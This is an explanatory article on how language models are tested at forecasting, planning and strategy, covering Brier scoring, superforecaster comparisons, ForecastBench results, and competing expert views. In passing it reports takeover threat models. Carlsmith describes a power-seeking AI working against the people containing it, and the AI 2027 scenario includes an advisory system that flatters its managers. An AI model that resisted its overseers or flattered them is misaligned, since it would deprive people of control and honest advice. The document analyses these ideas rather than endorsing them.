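# Forecasting, long-range planning and strategic play in current language models

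## What forecasting, planning and strategic play are, and how they are scored

Forecasting, planning and strategic play are abilities that researchers test in language models, the AI systems behind products such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Forecasting means predicting what will happen, usually by giving a probability. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Strategic play means choosing actions against opponents who choose theirs in response.

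A threatened port strike shows the difference between forecasting, planning and strategic play. An analyst at a shipping firm who puts the chance of a strike before March at 30% has made a forecast. A colleague who works out which ships to reroute, and in what order, so that every cargo still arrives on time has made a plan. The manager who bargains with the union is playing strategically, because the union studies each offer and adjusts its demands. The abilities build on one another, since a planner has to foresee what each action will lead to and a negotiator has to plan against someone who is also planning. But skill at one does not guarantee skill at the next, and an analyst who forecasts strikes well may still be bad at rerouting ships.

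Each ability also needs its own kind of score. Testers score a forecast by comparing its probability with the outcome. They score a plan by whether its actions reach the goal, and a planner by how long a task it can get through before it fails. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A score for strategic play is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the opponent is, because winning half of one's games against champions may take more skill than winning nine in ten against beginners.

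A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Its developers adjust the connections in its network after each error it makes in predicting enormous amounts of existing writing. They then train it further by rewarding good answers, so that it follows instructions and reasons in writing before it replies. An agent is a language model that acts in steps with tools, such as a search engine, and sees the result of each step before it takes the next. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model on its own as the simplest agent, one that takes a single step and can only answer. The program around a model, called its scaffold, supplies prompts, searches and memory, and may combine several answers into one. A published score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and the same model can score higher or lower with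 a different scaffold.

The results matter partly because some arguments that people could lose control of AI depend on these abilities. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as business, military and political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up, whereas a capable system with the wrong objectives might work against the people containing it. He acknowledges in a footnote that the most powerful human actors have been groups such as countries and corporations. An AI system that could disempower humanity would therefore have to outplan governments and firms, and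 beating individual clever people is weak evidence that it could.

### The Brier score

A forecast that anyone can score needs a precise question, a date and a rule for deciding the answer. The forecaster then states a probability using only information available at the time. Most tests of language models grade that probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

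(*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the questions can score 0.25 by always saying 50%. Testers average the scores over all the questions.

The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the true chance of an event is *q*. The score that a forecaster can expect from stating *p* is

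*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on the forecaster, and it vanishes when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, while 100% has 0.20 and 50% has 0.25. Statisticians call this score strictly proper because only forecasting the true chance gives the best expected score. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%, is not proper, because it treats 51% and 99% as the same answer. The logarithmic score is also proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinitely bad score.

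Older papers often use a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for both outcomes and so runs from 0 to 2. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a 90% forecast, which scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. On yes-or-no questions, scores on this scale are twice those on the modern one, so anyone comparing an old human score with a new model's has to halve the human score first.

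Good forecasters can score badly on a single question. In September 2011 Mellers and colleagues asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Their best forecasters started at roughly 20%, which was about how often such things happened, and lowered their estimates as the months passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the 0-to-2 scale, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Over hundreds of questions such bad luck mostly averages out, unless the outcomes are correlated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who treated one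 result as certain would have had an even chance of scoring very well or very badly. When many forecasters compete, the top scorer tends to be someone who took a gamble like this and got lucky.

### Calibration and the difficulty of questions

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. To measure this, testers sort forecasts into bins by probability and compare the probabilities in each bin with the share of its events that happened.

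Good calibration is valuable, but a well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, with a separate yes-or-no question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is clearly more useful, and her Brier score is better, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

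A standard decomposition, which Mellers and colleagues apply to their own forecasters, shows where the difference comes from:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability.

Resolution is the skill of distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. The uniform 1% forecast has no resolution. Variability depends only on how often the events occur, not on the forecaster's skill. Rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather is more changeable.

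Scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly because the outcomes differ in variability. A forecaster who knows only that events of some type happen a fraction *b* of the time, and always forecasts *b*, can expect a score of *b*(1 − *b*). This is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time, so a forecaster can score very well on rare events without any insight. Mixing the two types also distorts rankings. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test with 50 questions of each type. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the even ones averages 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events and a moderate improvement on the even ones, from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.1 and ranks higher.

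The timing of a forecast affects its score just as much. Superforecasters, the elite group in the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, averaged 0.25 on the 0-to-2 scale for forecasts made in the first week of a question and 0.07 for those made in the last week, when much of the uncertainty had gone. The choice of questions can also raise scores. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament's organisers left out easy questions by picking ones to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

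The same forecasters can score quite differently on two parts of one benchmark. ForecastBench, which is regularly refreshed, has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from data series such as share prices or counts of protests, while market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters scored 0.118 on dataset questions and 0.074 on market questions in the first round. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because the benchmark compares forecasts on unresolved market questions with the crowd's current probability, which is easier to score well against than a final outcome of 0 or 1. The sound way to compare forecasters is to use only questions that all of them answered. ForecastBench now also adjusts its scores statistically for difficulty.

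### Superforecasters and the median of a group

When researchers compare language models with people, they most often use superforecasters. The name comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to geopolitical events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won every year.

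After the first year the project placed its 60 top performers, about the best 2%, in five teams of 12. In the second year these teams beat every other group by a wide margin. Mellers and colleagues found no sign that their scores had slipped back towards the average, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky. The project kept selecting its top performers each year, and in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) Mellers and co-authors report that superforecasters stayed highly accurate over two consecutive years and hundreds of questions. They credit cognitive ability, task-specific skills, motivation and a stimulating environment, and conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

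Superforecasters' results came partly from how they worked. In the second year they made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, because they kept updating their forecasts, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Each also had eleven very good colleagues to argue with. Their record reflects able people working hard together, and the same person answering alone in an hour might do much worse. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) also objects that superforecasters are not a natural class, since Tetlock giving the top sixty forecasters a name is different from discovering that 2% of people are superforecasters.

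Researchers usually pool the human answers as well, which helps a lot. Suppose three people give 90%, 70% and 50% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, an average of 0.117. The mean of their forecasts is 70%, which scores 0.09. The score of the mean forecast always equals the members' average score minus the variance of their forecasts, so it is better than the average member's score whenever they disagree. The person who said 90% did better than the mean on this question, but the lucky person changes from question to question, while the group stays near the middle. The median doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it usually has a similar benefit and is barely affected by a single extreme answer.

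Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that the gain from simple averaging comes almost entirely from cancelling noise. Averaging does not remove errors that everyone shares. If forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, their average is also too cautious, so the Good Judgment Project would move it closer to 0% or 100%, for instance from 70% to 90%. This was unnecessary for the superforecaster teams, whose members had already told each other what they knew. Likewise, a scaffold that takes the median of several models' answers gains most when the models make different mistakes. When one run of one model is compared with the median of a group of people, the result partly reflects the group's advantage from combining forecasts.

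### What a fair comparison with people needs

Psychologists worked out the basic rules long before language models existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgments with statistical formulas. According to Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, he required that both have access to the same data and that the formula be tested on cases not used to build it. Forecasting tournaments apply a similar principle. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes them as contests on a level playing field between individuals, teams or algorithms.

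A fair comparison between language models and human forecasters requires first that both answer the same questions. This is hard to maintain because models change every few months and good human forecasters are expensive. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, notes that ForecastBench's superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024 and current AI systems are answering another, with a statistical adjustment used to compare them.

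Forecasters also need to have the same information for a comparison to be fair. In the first ForecastBench round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 0.133 on market questions with a standard prompt. When the testers added the crowd's forecast to the prompt, its score improved to 0.107, while on dataset questions it stayed at 0.138 with or without extra information. The better market score reflects the crowd's skill as much as the model's. A model with web search may find the crowd's forecast on its own. People can look it up too, and Paleka and colleagues suggest giving it to everyone and measuring how much each forecaster improves on it. Another problem is leakage, in which a model receives information about the outcome it is supposed to predict. Asking about events that have not happened yet avoids this risk, which is constant in tests on past events.

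Equal time is harder to define, since a model can read in seconds what takes a person an afternoon. Testers can set a common deadline and report the effort on each side. Karger and colleagues gave each of 39 superforecasters nine days and 20 random questions. Roughly halfway through, the participants could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer further questions. Model developers received their questions 24 hours before the same deadline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, lists details to report about a human baseline, all of which are relevant in other fields too: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and any important difference from the test that the AI took.

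Testers who compare a model with humans have to say whether they mean an individual, a team or an organisation. ForecastBench's human score uses the median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question, after discussion. A typical superforecaster working alone would probably do worse, although Harford calls it the score of the "typical superforecaster". A government or a large firm has staff who divide up the work, private information, and the money and authority to change the outcome it is predicting. ForecastBench doesn't measure these advantages, so a model that matched its superforecasters would have matched a small group of careful people with access to the web.

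## Three views of where the evidence points

People who have seen the same test scores disagree about whether AI will outplan governments and firms. Some expect it to pass the best human strategists soon, because its scores keep rising and they see no reason for the scores to level off at human performance. Others think the future is mostly unpredictable, so even a far more intelligent system would foresee little more than a good human team does now. A third group doubts that language models can keep a long plan coherent, however well they answer single questions.

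### AI is overtaking human strategic judgment

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued from rising scores that AI systems would soon overtake professional forecasters. His main evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that compares people and AI systems on a common scale. He estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31 points and that Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, whom the platform picks and pays for their strong records, scored 36. Models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would close the gap in roughly six months.

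Alexander arrived at the figure of 31 by extrapolation. He extended the trend line for ordinary models to July, then added nine months of progress to account for the scaffolds that specialist firms build around them. He took the nine months from a Metaculus comparison that was already about nine months old, and several people in the field told him it understated what the firms could do.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) suggests a reason why AI forecasting should keep improving. A year earlier, Robert de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. He argues that people often fall back on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An AI agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week, so it can base almost every part of a forecast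 on historical frequencies and detailed research. For one question, an agent built by the forecasting company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the answer, but he also says that the agents are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

Alexander thinks success at forecasting would mean more than success at chess or protein folding. He calls forecasting "a messy human-level skill with contributions from all of our higher faculties". If he is right, a model that gets better at reasoning in general should also get better at forecasting, and a model that forecasts far better than people may soon far surpass them in research, persuasion and strategy.

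The argument also depends on human skill being an unremarkable point on the scale. In a follow-up, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters instead of levelling off near them. He compares forecasting with chess. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have put the human back in front. Programs have since improved enough to give up 2.4 pawns. Some readers of his draft objected that a chess program can train on millions of games against itself, while a forecaster can't replay history. Alexander agreed, but said this affects how hard it is to build a better forecaster, whereas his point was about how far the best people fall short of perfect play. Chess programs do show such a gap in chess, but they are weaker evidence about elections, because the rules of chess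 leave nothing to chance.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. It argues that biology limits people at both in ways that don't apply to machines, which can think faster and copy themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a person can predict who will win a contest without predicting the moves. A beginner playing Stockfish, a leading chess program, can be sure of losing without knowing how. On this argument, a general's inability to imagine how an AI system would outmanoeuvre an army is little reason to think it couldn't. The comparison works only if extra skill leads to winning as reliably in the real world as it does in chess.

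*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes how AI could outdo whole organisations as well as individuals. In it, a company called OpenBrain automates its own research and by September 2027 runs 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast, so each week amounts to a year for the collective. The copies have far fewer factions than a human workforce, and no copy minds being shut down.

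Even in *AI 2027*, however, this workforce speeds up research only about 50-fold. It does as many hours of thinking as some 15 million people, but it has to wait for computers to run its experiments. A business or military strategist would also have to wait, for customers and voters to react and for ships to move. The scenario also limits how well AI advises on strategy. Agent-3, an earlier system, advises OpenBrain's managers and builds a good record on short-term decisions, but it is less useful where a decision's effects are hard to judge, because it tends to flatter people.

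The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. The estimate draws on a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, about how much AI is accelerating work at the AI company Anthropic. Tadepalli objects that the report covers only AI research. People who expect slower progress usually say that an excellent AI researcher would still need data from other fields, which can be slow to collect. Strategy is a plausible example, since wars and mergers are rare and it takes years to learn whether a plan was good.

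### Foresight has a low ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. If Alexander is right, this prediction will fail. They were especially confident that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of people with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

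Narayanan and Kapoor begin with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they compare AI systems with people who use AI. In tasks that reward sheer speed of calculation, such as chess, the person adds almost nothing to the machine. But they think few real-world tasks are like chess.

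Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many other tasks, most of the remaining mistakes are irreducible error, which no forecaster could remove because nothing knowable beforehand determines the event. A fair coin is the extreme case, since no amount of intelligence improves on a forecast of 50%. They believe geopolitics involves enough chance of this sort that "human performance is essentially near that limit".

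Their argument depends on that last premise, which they offer as a prediction and do not measure. They also say they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. This matters because a model could beat people just by stating its confidence more accurately, without foreseeing anything that people had missed. Their discussion of arms races explicitly excludes military AI, so they are not arguing that AI would be no better than people at fighting wars.

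*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, lists the prediction among claims that events have falsified or soon will. De Neufville reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor ruled out only a meaningful AI lead, and they would expect a tie if both sides were close to the limit.

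Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, denies that there has been a proper contest between them and AI. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, it says that no leading AI company has accepted its open invitation. It also says that Metaculus's Pro Forecasters are not its superforecasters, whose accuracy comes from pooling the forecasts of a diverse group. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but its complaint is reasonable, since Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

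In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan restated the broader position. He said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That is a real concession to the view in *AI 2027*, which describes such a discontinuity. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but thinks that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he looks forward to a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI.

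*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, reaches a similar conclusion about long-range planning through a different argument. They wrote it when GPT-3 was still their example of a successful language model. They distinguish work that others can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a bridge design or software, from strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out. They expect AI to surpass people at much of the first kind of work, including software engineering and hacking, but doubt that it will do so at running companies and countries.

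The main reason is that extra skill helps less and less as the horizon lengthens. For forecasts a few days ahead, weather forecasters with powerful computers easily beat simple rules. Further out, small unknowns grow until their models do no better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman think economies and societies behave the same way, partly because they contain so many people who are themselves hard to predict. They cite Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can, and focus on the ones in between.

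They then compare two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs every part of the other. The fully AI-run firm gains an advantage only if its chief executive's long-term strategies are much better than a person's. Such a strategy might resemble a queen sacrifice in chess, where the only full explanation is an enormous tree of possible replies. A board would have to follow it blindly for years before learning whether it worked. By contrast, an AI adviser that recommends selling at a loss to gain market share can explain why, and the board can check the result.

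Barak and Edelman also cite data from Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who later became chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors about 1.2. They argue that if rapid processing of information were the key to leadership, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average. This evidence is suggestive at best, because companies also select for ambition, contacts and charm, and we can infer little from differences among Swedish recruits about a system that can read every document a company produces.

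Barak and Edelman's chaos argument is stronger, but it limits prediction more than it limits strategy. A shipping firm can't know next month's weather, but if it has better forecasts for the next six days and reroutes its ships every morning, it will still beat a rival that plans once a week. An AI system that noticed changes sooner and replanned faster could gain in the same way without seeing any further ahead. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that six-day weather forecasts have improved greatly since 1990. He says some barrier must exist, but it is unclear whether it lies just above today's best or "light-years beyond it". One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay added that an AI system would need to find only one long-term strategy that people could not match, while Barak and Edelman have to show that there are none.

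### Models do not hold together over long tasks

In the 2024 paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Arizona State University computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves. A conventional planning program searches by trying an action, working out the result, and backing up if it leads nowhere. A language model spends about the same computation on every word it writes, however hard the problem, so the researchers concluded that it could not be searching in this way and was probably adapting plans memorized from its training text.

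They supported this with puzzles about stacking blocks. When testers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast", the puzzles' logic stayed the same but the models' accuracy collapsed. The new names would not have affected a program that really searched for a plan. The models were also poor at finding errors in their own plans. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed using the models to suggest plans and a separate, reliable program to check each one.

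Part of this argument is weaker now that developers train models to reason at length before they answer, which lets the models use more computation on harder problems. Kambhampati's own group found later in 2024 that o1, OpenAI's first model of this type, did much better on the block puzzles, although its accuracy dropped as the plans got longer. The case for an outside check has held up better, because a model that usually plans correctly can still make mistakes with serious consequences.

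Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, raised a different doubt in a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Stories in which AI takes over the world depend on the AI pursuing one goal consistently. He asked small groups of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models. Some people ranked them by intelligence and others by how coherently they behave, and those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. A person may plan a diet and then order cake, for example, which is less coherent than a worm looking for food. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a very capable AI may also be a "hot mess", whose actions do not serve any consistent goal. In 2026 he and co-authors reported experiments in which models' errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned.

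His survey recorded impressions, and people may call an ant coherent only because they know little about what it does. Incoherent systems can also be quite powerful. Governments, for example, constantly contradict themselves but still plan better than any individual citizen.

Simple arithmetic makes long tasks look even harder. If an agent has a chance *e* of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps is

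(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, an agent gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Barak and Edelman point out that the same calculation applies to training. If a system receives a reward only at the end of a long sequence, and any step can lead to a dead end, it rarely gets a signal it can learn from. Chess programs can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company cannot undo a failed product launch.

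The formula assumes that mistakes are final. An agent that notices its errors and repairs them can go on much longer, and some agents now do. Google announced in May 2026 that a few dozen of its agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found much to criticise in the announcement, writing in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. For example, the single prompt that Google advertised ran to thousands of lines, and the company had built a system to kill and restart agents that got stuck. They still counted the project as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting confused. Their judgement carries weight because they are sceptical of most such announcements.

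Software is an easy case, however, because the agent finds out within seconds whether a program runs or crashes. A negotiator may not discover a bad concession for months. In an August 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, based on what they describe as early evidence from two case studies.

### How the views can be partly true together

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. The two views describe very different futures overall, but their claims about particular abilities are easier to combine.

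In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026), Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, argues that most forecasting questions are like predicting next month's weather. Years earlier, he and some co-authors had found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, were only slightly more accurate than simple statistics at predicting ball games and film revenues. He therefore expects AI to become only slightly better than the best people at forecasting. But he expects it to become "wildly superhuman at most things", and regards chess, mathematics and programming as early signs of that.

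Reeves and Alexander disagree about what a plateau in forecasting would mean. Alexander calls forecasting "a great test case". If models level off at the standard of top humans, he says, perhaps there is something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. Reeves thinks this gives them far too much credit. He compares it to predicting that AI will never beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, and concluding that superintelligence would be no big deal. Reeves has the stronger argument if the plateau comes from chance in the events being forecast. If it comes from a limit in the models, such as having learned all they can from human writing, it is more likely to appear in other skills too.

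Even if accuracy has a ceiling, forecasts could still become much cheaper. Alexander asked an AI system from the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and estimated a 7% chance. Preseen's system put it at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster at 5% to 10%. Nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was right, and they may all have made the same mistake. But Alexander reckons that a team of superforecasters would have charged tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks. An organisation that can afford a forecast before every decision may plan better than one that commissions two a year, even if each forecast is no more accurate.

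Good forecasting does not imply coherence either. Answering one question takes minutes, and the forecaster can forget it afterwards. A model might correctly put the chance of a port strike at 30% and then, three months into rerouting the fleet, lose track of which cargoes it has already moved. Barak and Edelman expect something close to this mixture, with AI far ahead on short tasks that others can check and much less impressive on other tasks.

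People can also agree on the direction of AI progress and disagree about its speed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. He notes that each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with one about how fast and how far it will go. Someone could accept that AI will eventually outplan governments and still think that slow data collection, slow experiments and unreliable agents will delay this for decades.

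### The questions that divide them

Six questions separate these views, and evidence bears on each of them.

- Do models match the best human forecasters? Alexander and de Neufville think that the two are roughly level, while Good Judgment says that nobody has held a fair contest against its teams.
- Is there room above the best forecasters? This is where Alexander and Narayanan and Kapoor contradict each other most directly. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that a year would give a good idea of the answer and that two years should settle it.
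- Can models plan? If Kambhampati's criticism still holds, a model will do well on familiar problems and fail on new ones with the same logic, unless a separate program checks its work.
- Do they stay coherent? Long-horizon coherence means keeping to a goal, with accurate records and consistent decisions, over hundreds or thousands of steps. The collective in *AI 2027* could not function without it.
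- Do they beat opponents? Yudkowsky and Soares expect skill to tell as it does in chess. Barak and Edelman expect the unpredictability of other people to blunt it.
- Do organisations that use AI keep pace? The strategic gap is the difference between what AI systems and the best human organisations can achieve in foreseeing events, planning and outmanoeuvring opponents. Better models widen it only if they improve faster than the organisations that employ them. A government with AI advisers is a much harder opponent than one without.

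## How models score against superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench provides most of the evidence on whether models match superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up. Critics object that the human forecasts are old, that many of the questions suit machines, and that a model can score well by repeating existing crowd forecasts.

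### How the benchmark works

All ForecastBench questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, which rules out leakage. Every two weeks a program picks 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average. The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

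People on a prediction market trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents amounts to a forecast of 36%. ForecastBench shows forecasters the price, or the crowd's forecast on platforms without trading, from when the program picked the questions, usually ten days before the deadline. The institute keeps one leaderboard for models without tools. The claim of parity concerns its other one, the tournament leaderboard, on which developers may use any scaffold.

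AI systems have answered new questions every two weeks since 2024, but the 39 superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis that recomputed the leaderboard from its public data, reports that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. The latest AI systems have no questions in common with the superforecasters, so any comparison depends on a statistical adjustment.

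### The difficulty adjustment and the Brier Index

The adjustment gives forecasters less credit for doing well on easy questions and penalizes them less for doing badly on hard ones. In their October 2025 post *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain that it measures difficulty differently for ForecastBench's two kinds of question.

For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. If the price is 60% and the event happens, the price scores 0.16. A forecaster who gave 80% scores 0.04, so her adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12, and a negative score means she beat the market. ForecastBench can then rank a forecaster from 2024 against one from 2026 by how far each beat the market at the time.

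Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from everyone's scores. It fits a model in which each score is a sum:

score = forecaster's level + question's difficulty + noise.

If superforecasters beat an older model by 0.03 on questions from 2024, and a newer model beats that older model by 0.03 on questions from 2026, the adjustment rates the newer model and the superforecasters as equal. This works only if the older model was as good in 2026 as in 2024, but a model's knowledge of the world goes out of date. If the older model has become worse, the newer one looks better than it is. To limit this problem, the institute leaves a model out of the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past the end of its training data. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters'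 true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown results on a new scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Higher is better on this scale. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100.

The superforecasters' results on 57 market questions illustrate the conversion. Their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. To convert this back to an ordinary Brier score, the institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The result is 0.0596, and its square root is 0.244. This gives a Brier Index of 75.6, which is not the percentage of questions they got right.

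Unlike the Brier score, the index is not strictly proper. On a single question it rewards a forecaster for rounding to 0% or 100%, as readers pointed out after the institute had claimed otherwise. Over hundreds of questions that incentive almost disappears. A bigger problem is that scores are comparable only if they are from the same day, because the average difficulty changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions had become harder, although their adjusted score had not changed.

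### From a clear human lead to a near tie

In the original study, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters were much more accurate than all 17 models tested. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was more accurate than the superforecasters on only 31% of the questions, and the gap was statistically significant (p < 0.001). It did about as well as the median forecast of 500 members of the public, who each had an hour to answer 20 questions.

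A year later the public's median had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. The best model, now GPT-4.5, still had a Brier score 25% worse than the superforecasters'. In October 2025 the institute opened the tournament leaderboard to outside teams, and two of them soon passed every model the institute ran itself. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe both teams' methods in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The AI company xAI gave its Grok model web search, asked it for eight forecasts on each question and averaged them. The forecasting company Cassi AI built a system that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

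In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* still reported a wide human lead on market questions. Cassi entered a new version of its system in May, and by the end of June that version had overtaken the superforecasters on those questions.

| Date | Questions and scale | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 questions | All, Brier score (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Karger and colleagues |
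| October 2025 | All, adjusted Brier score | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | Bastani and colleagues |
| March 2026 | All, adjusted Brier score | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi and xAI) | Kučinskas and colleagues |
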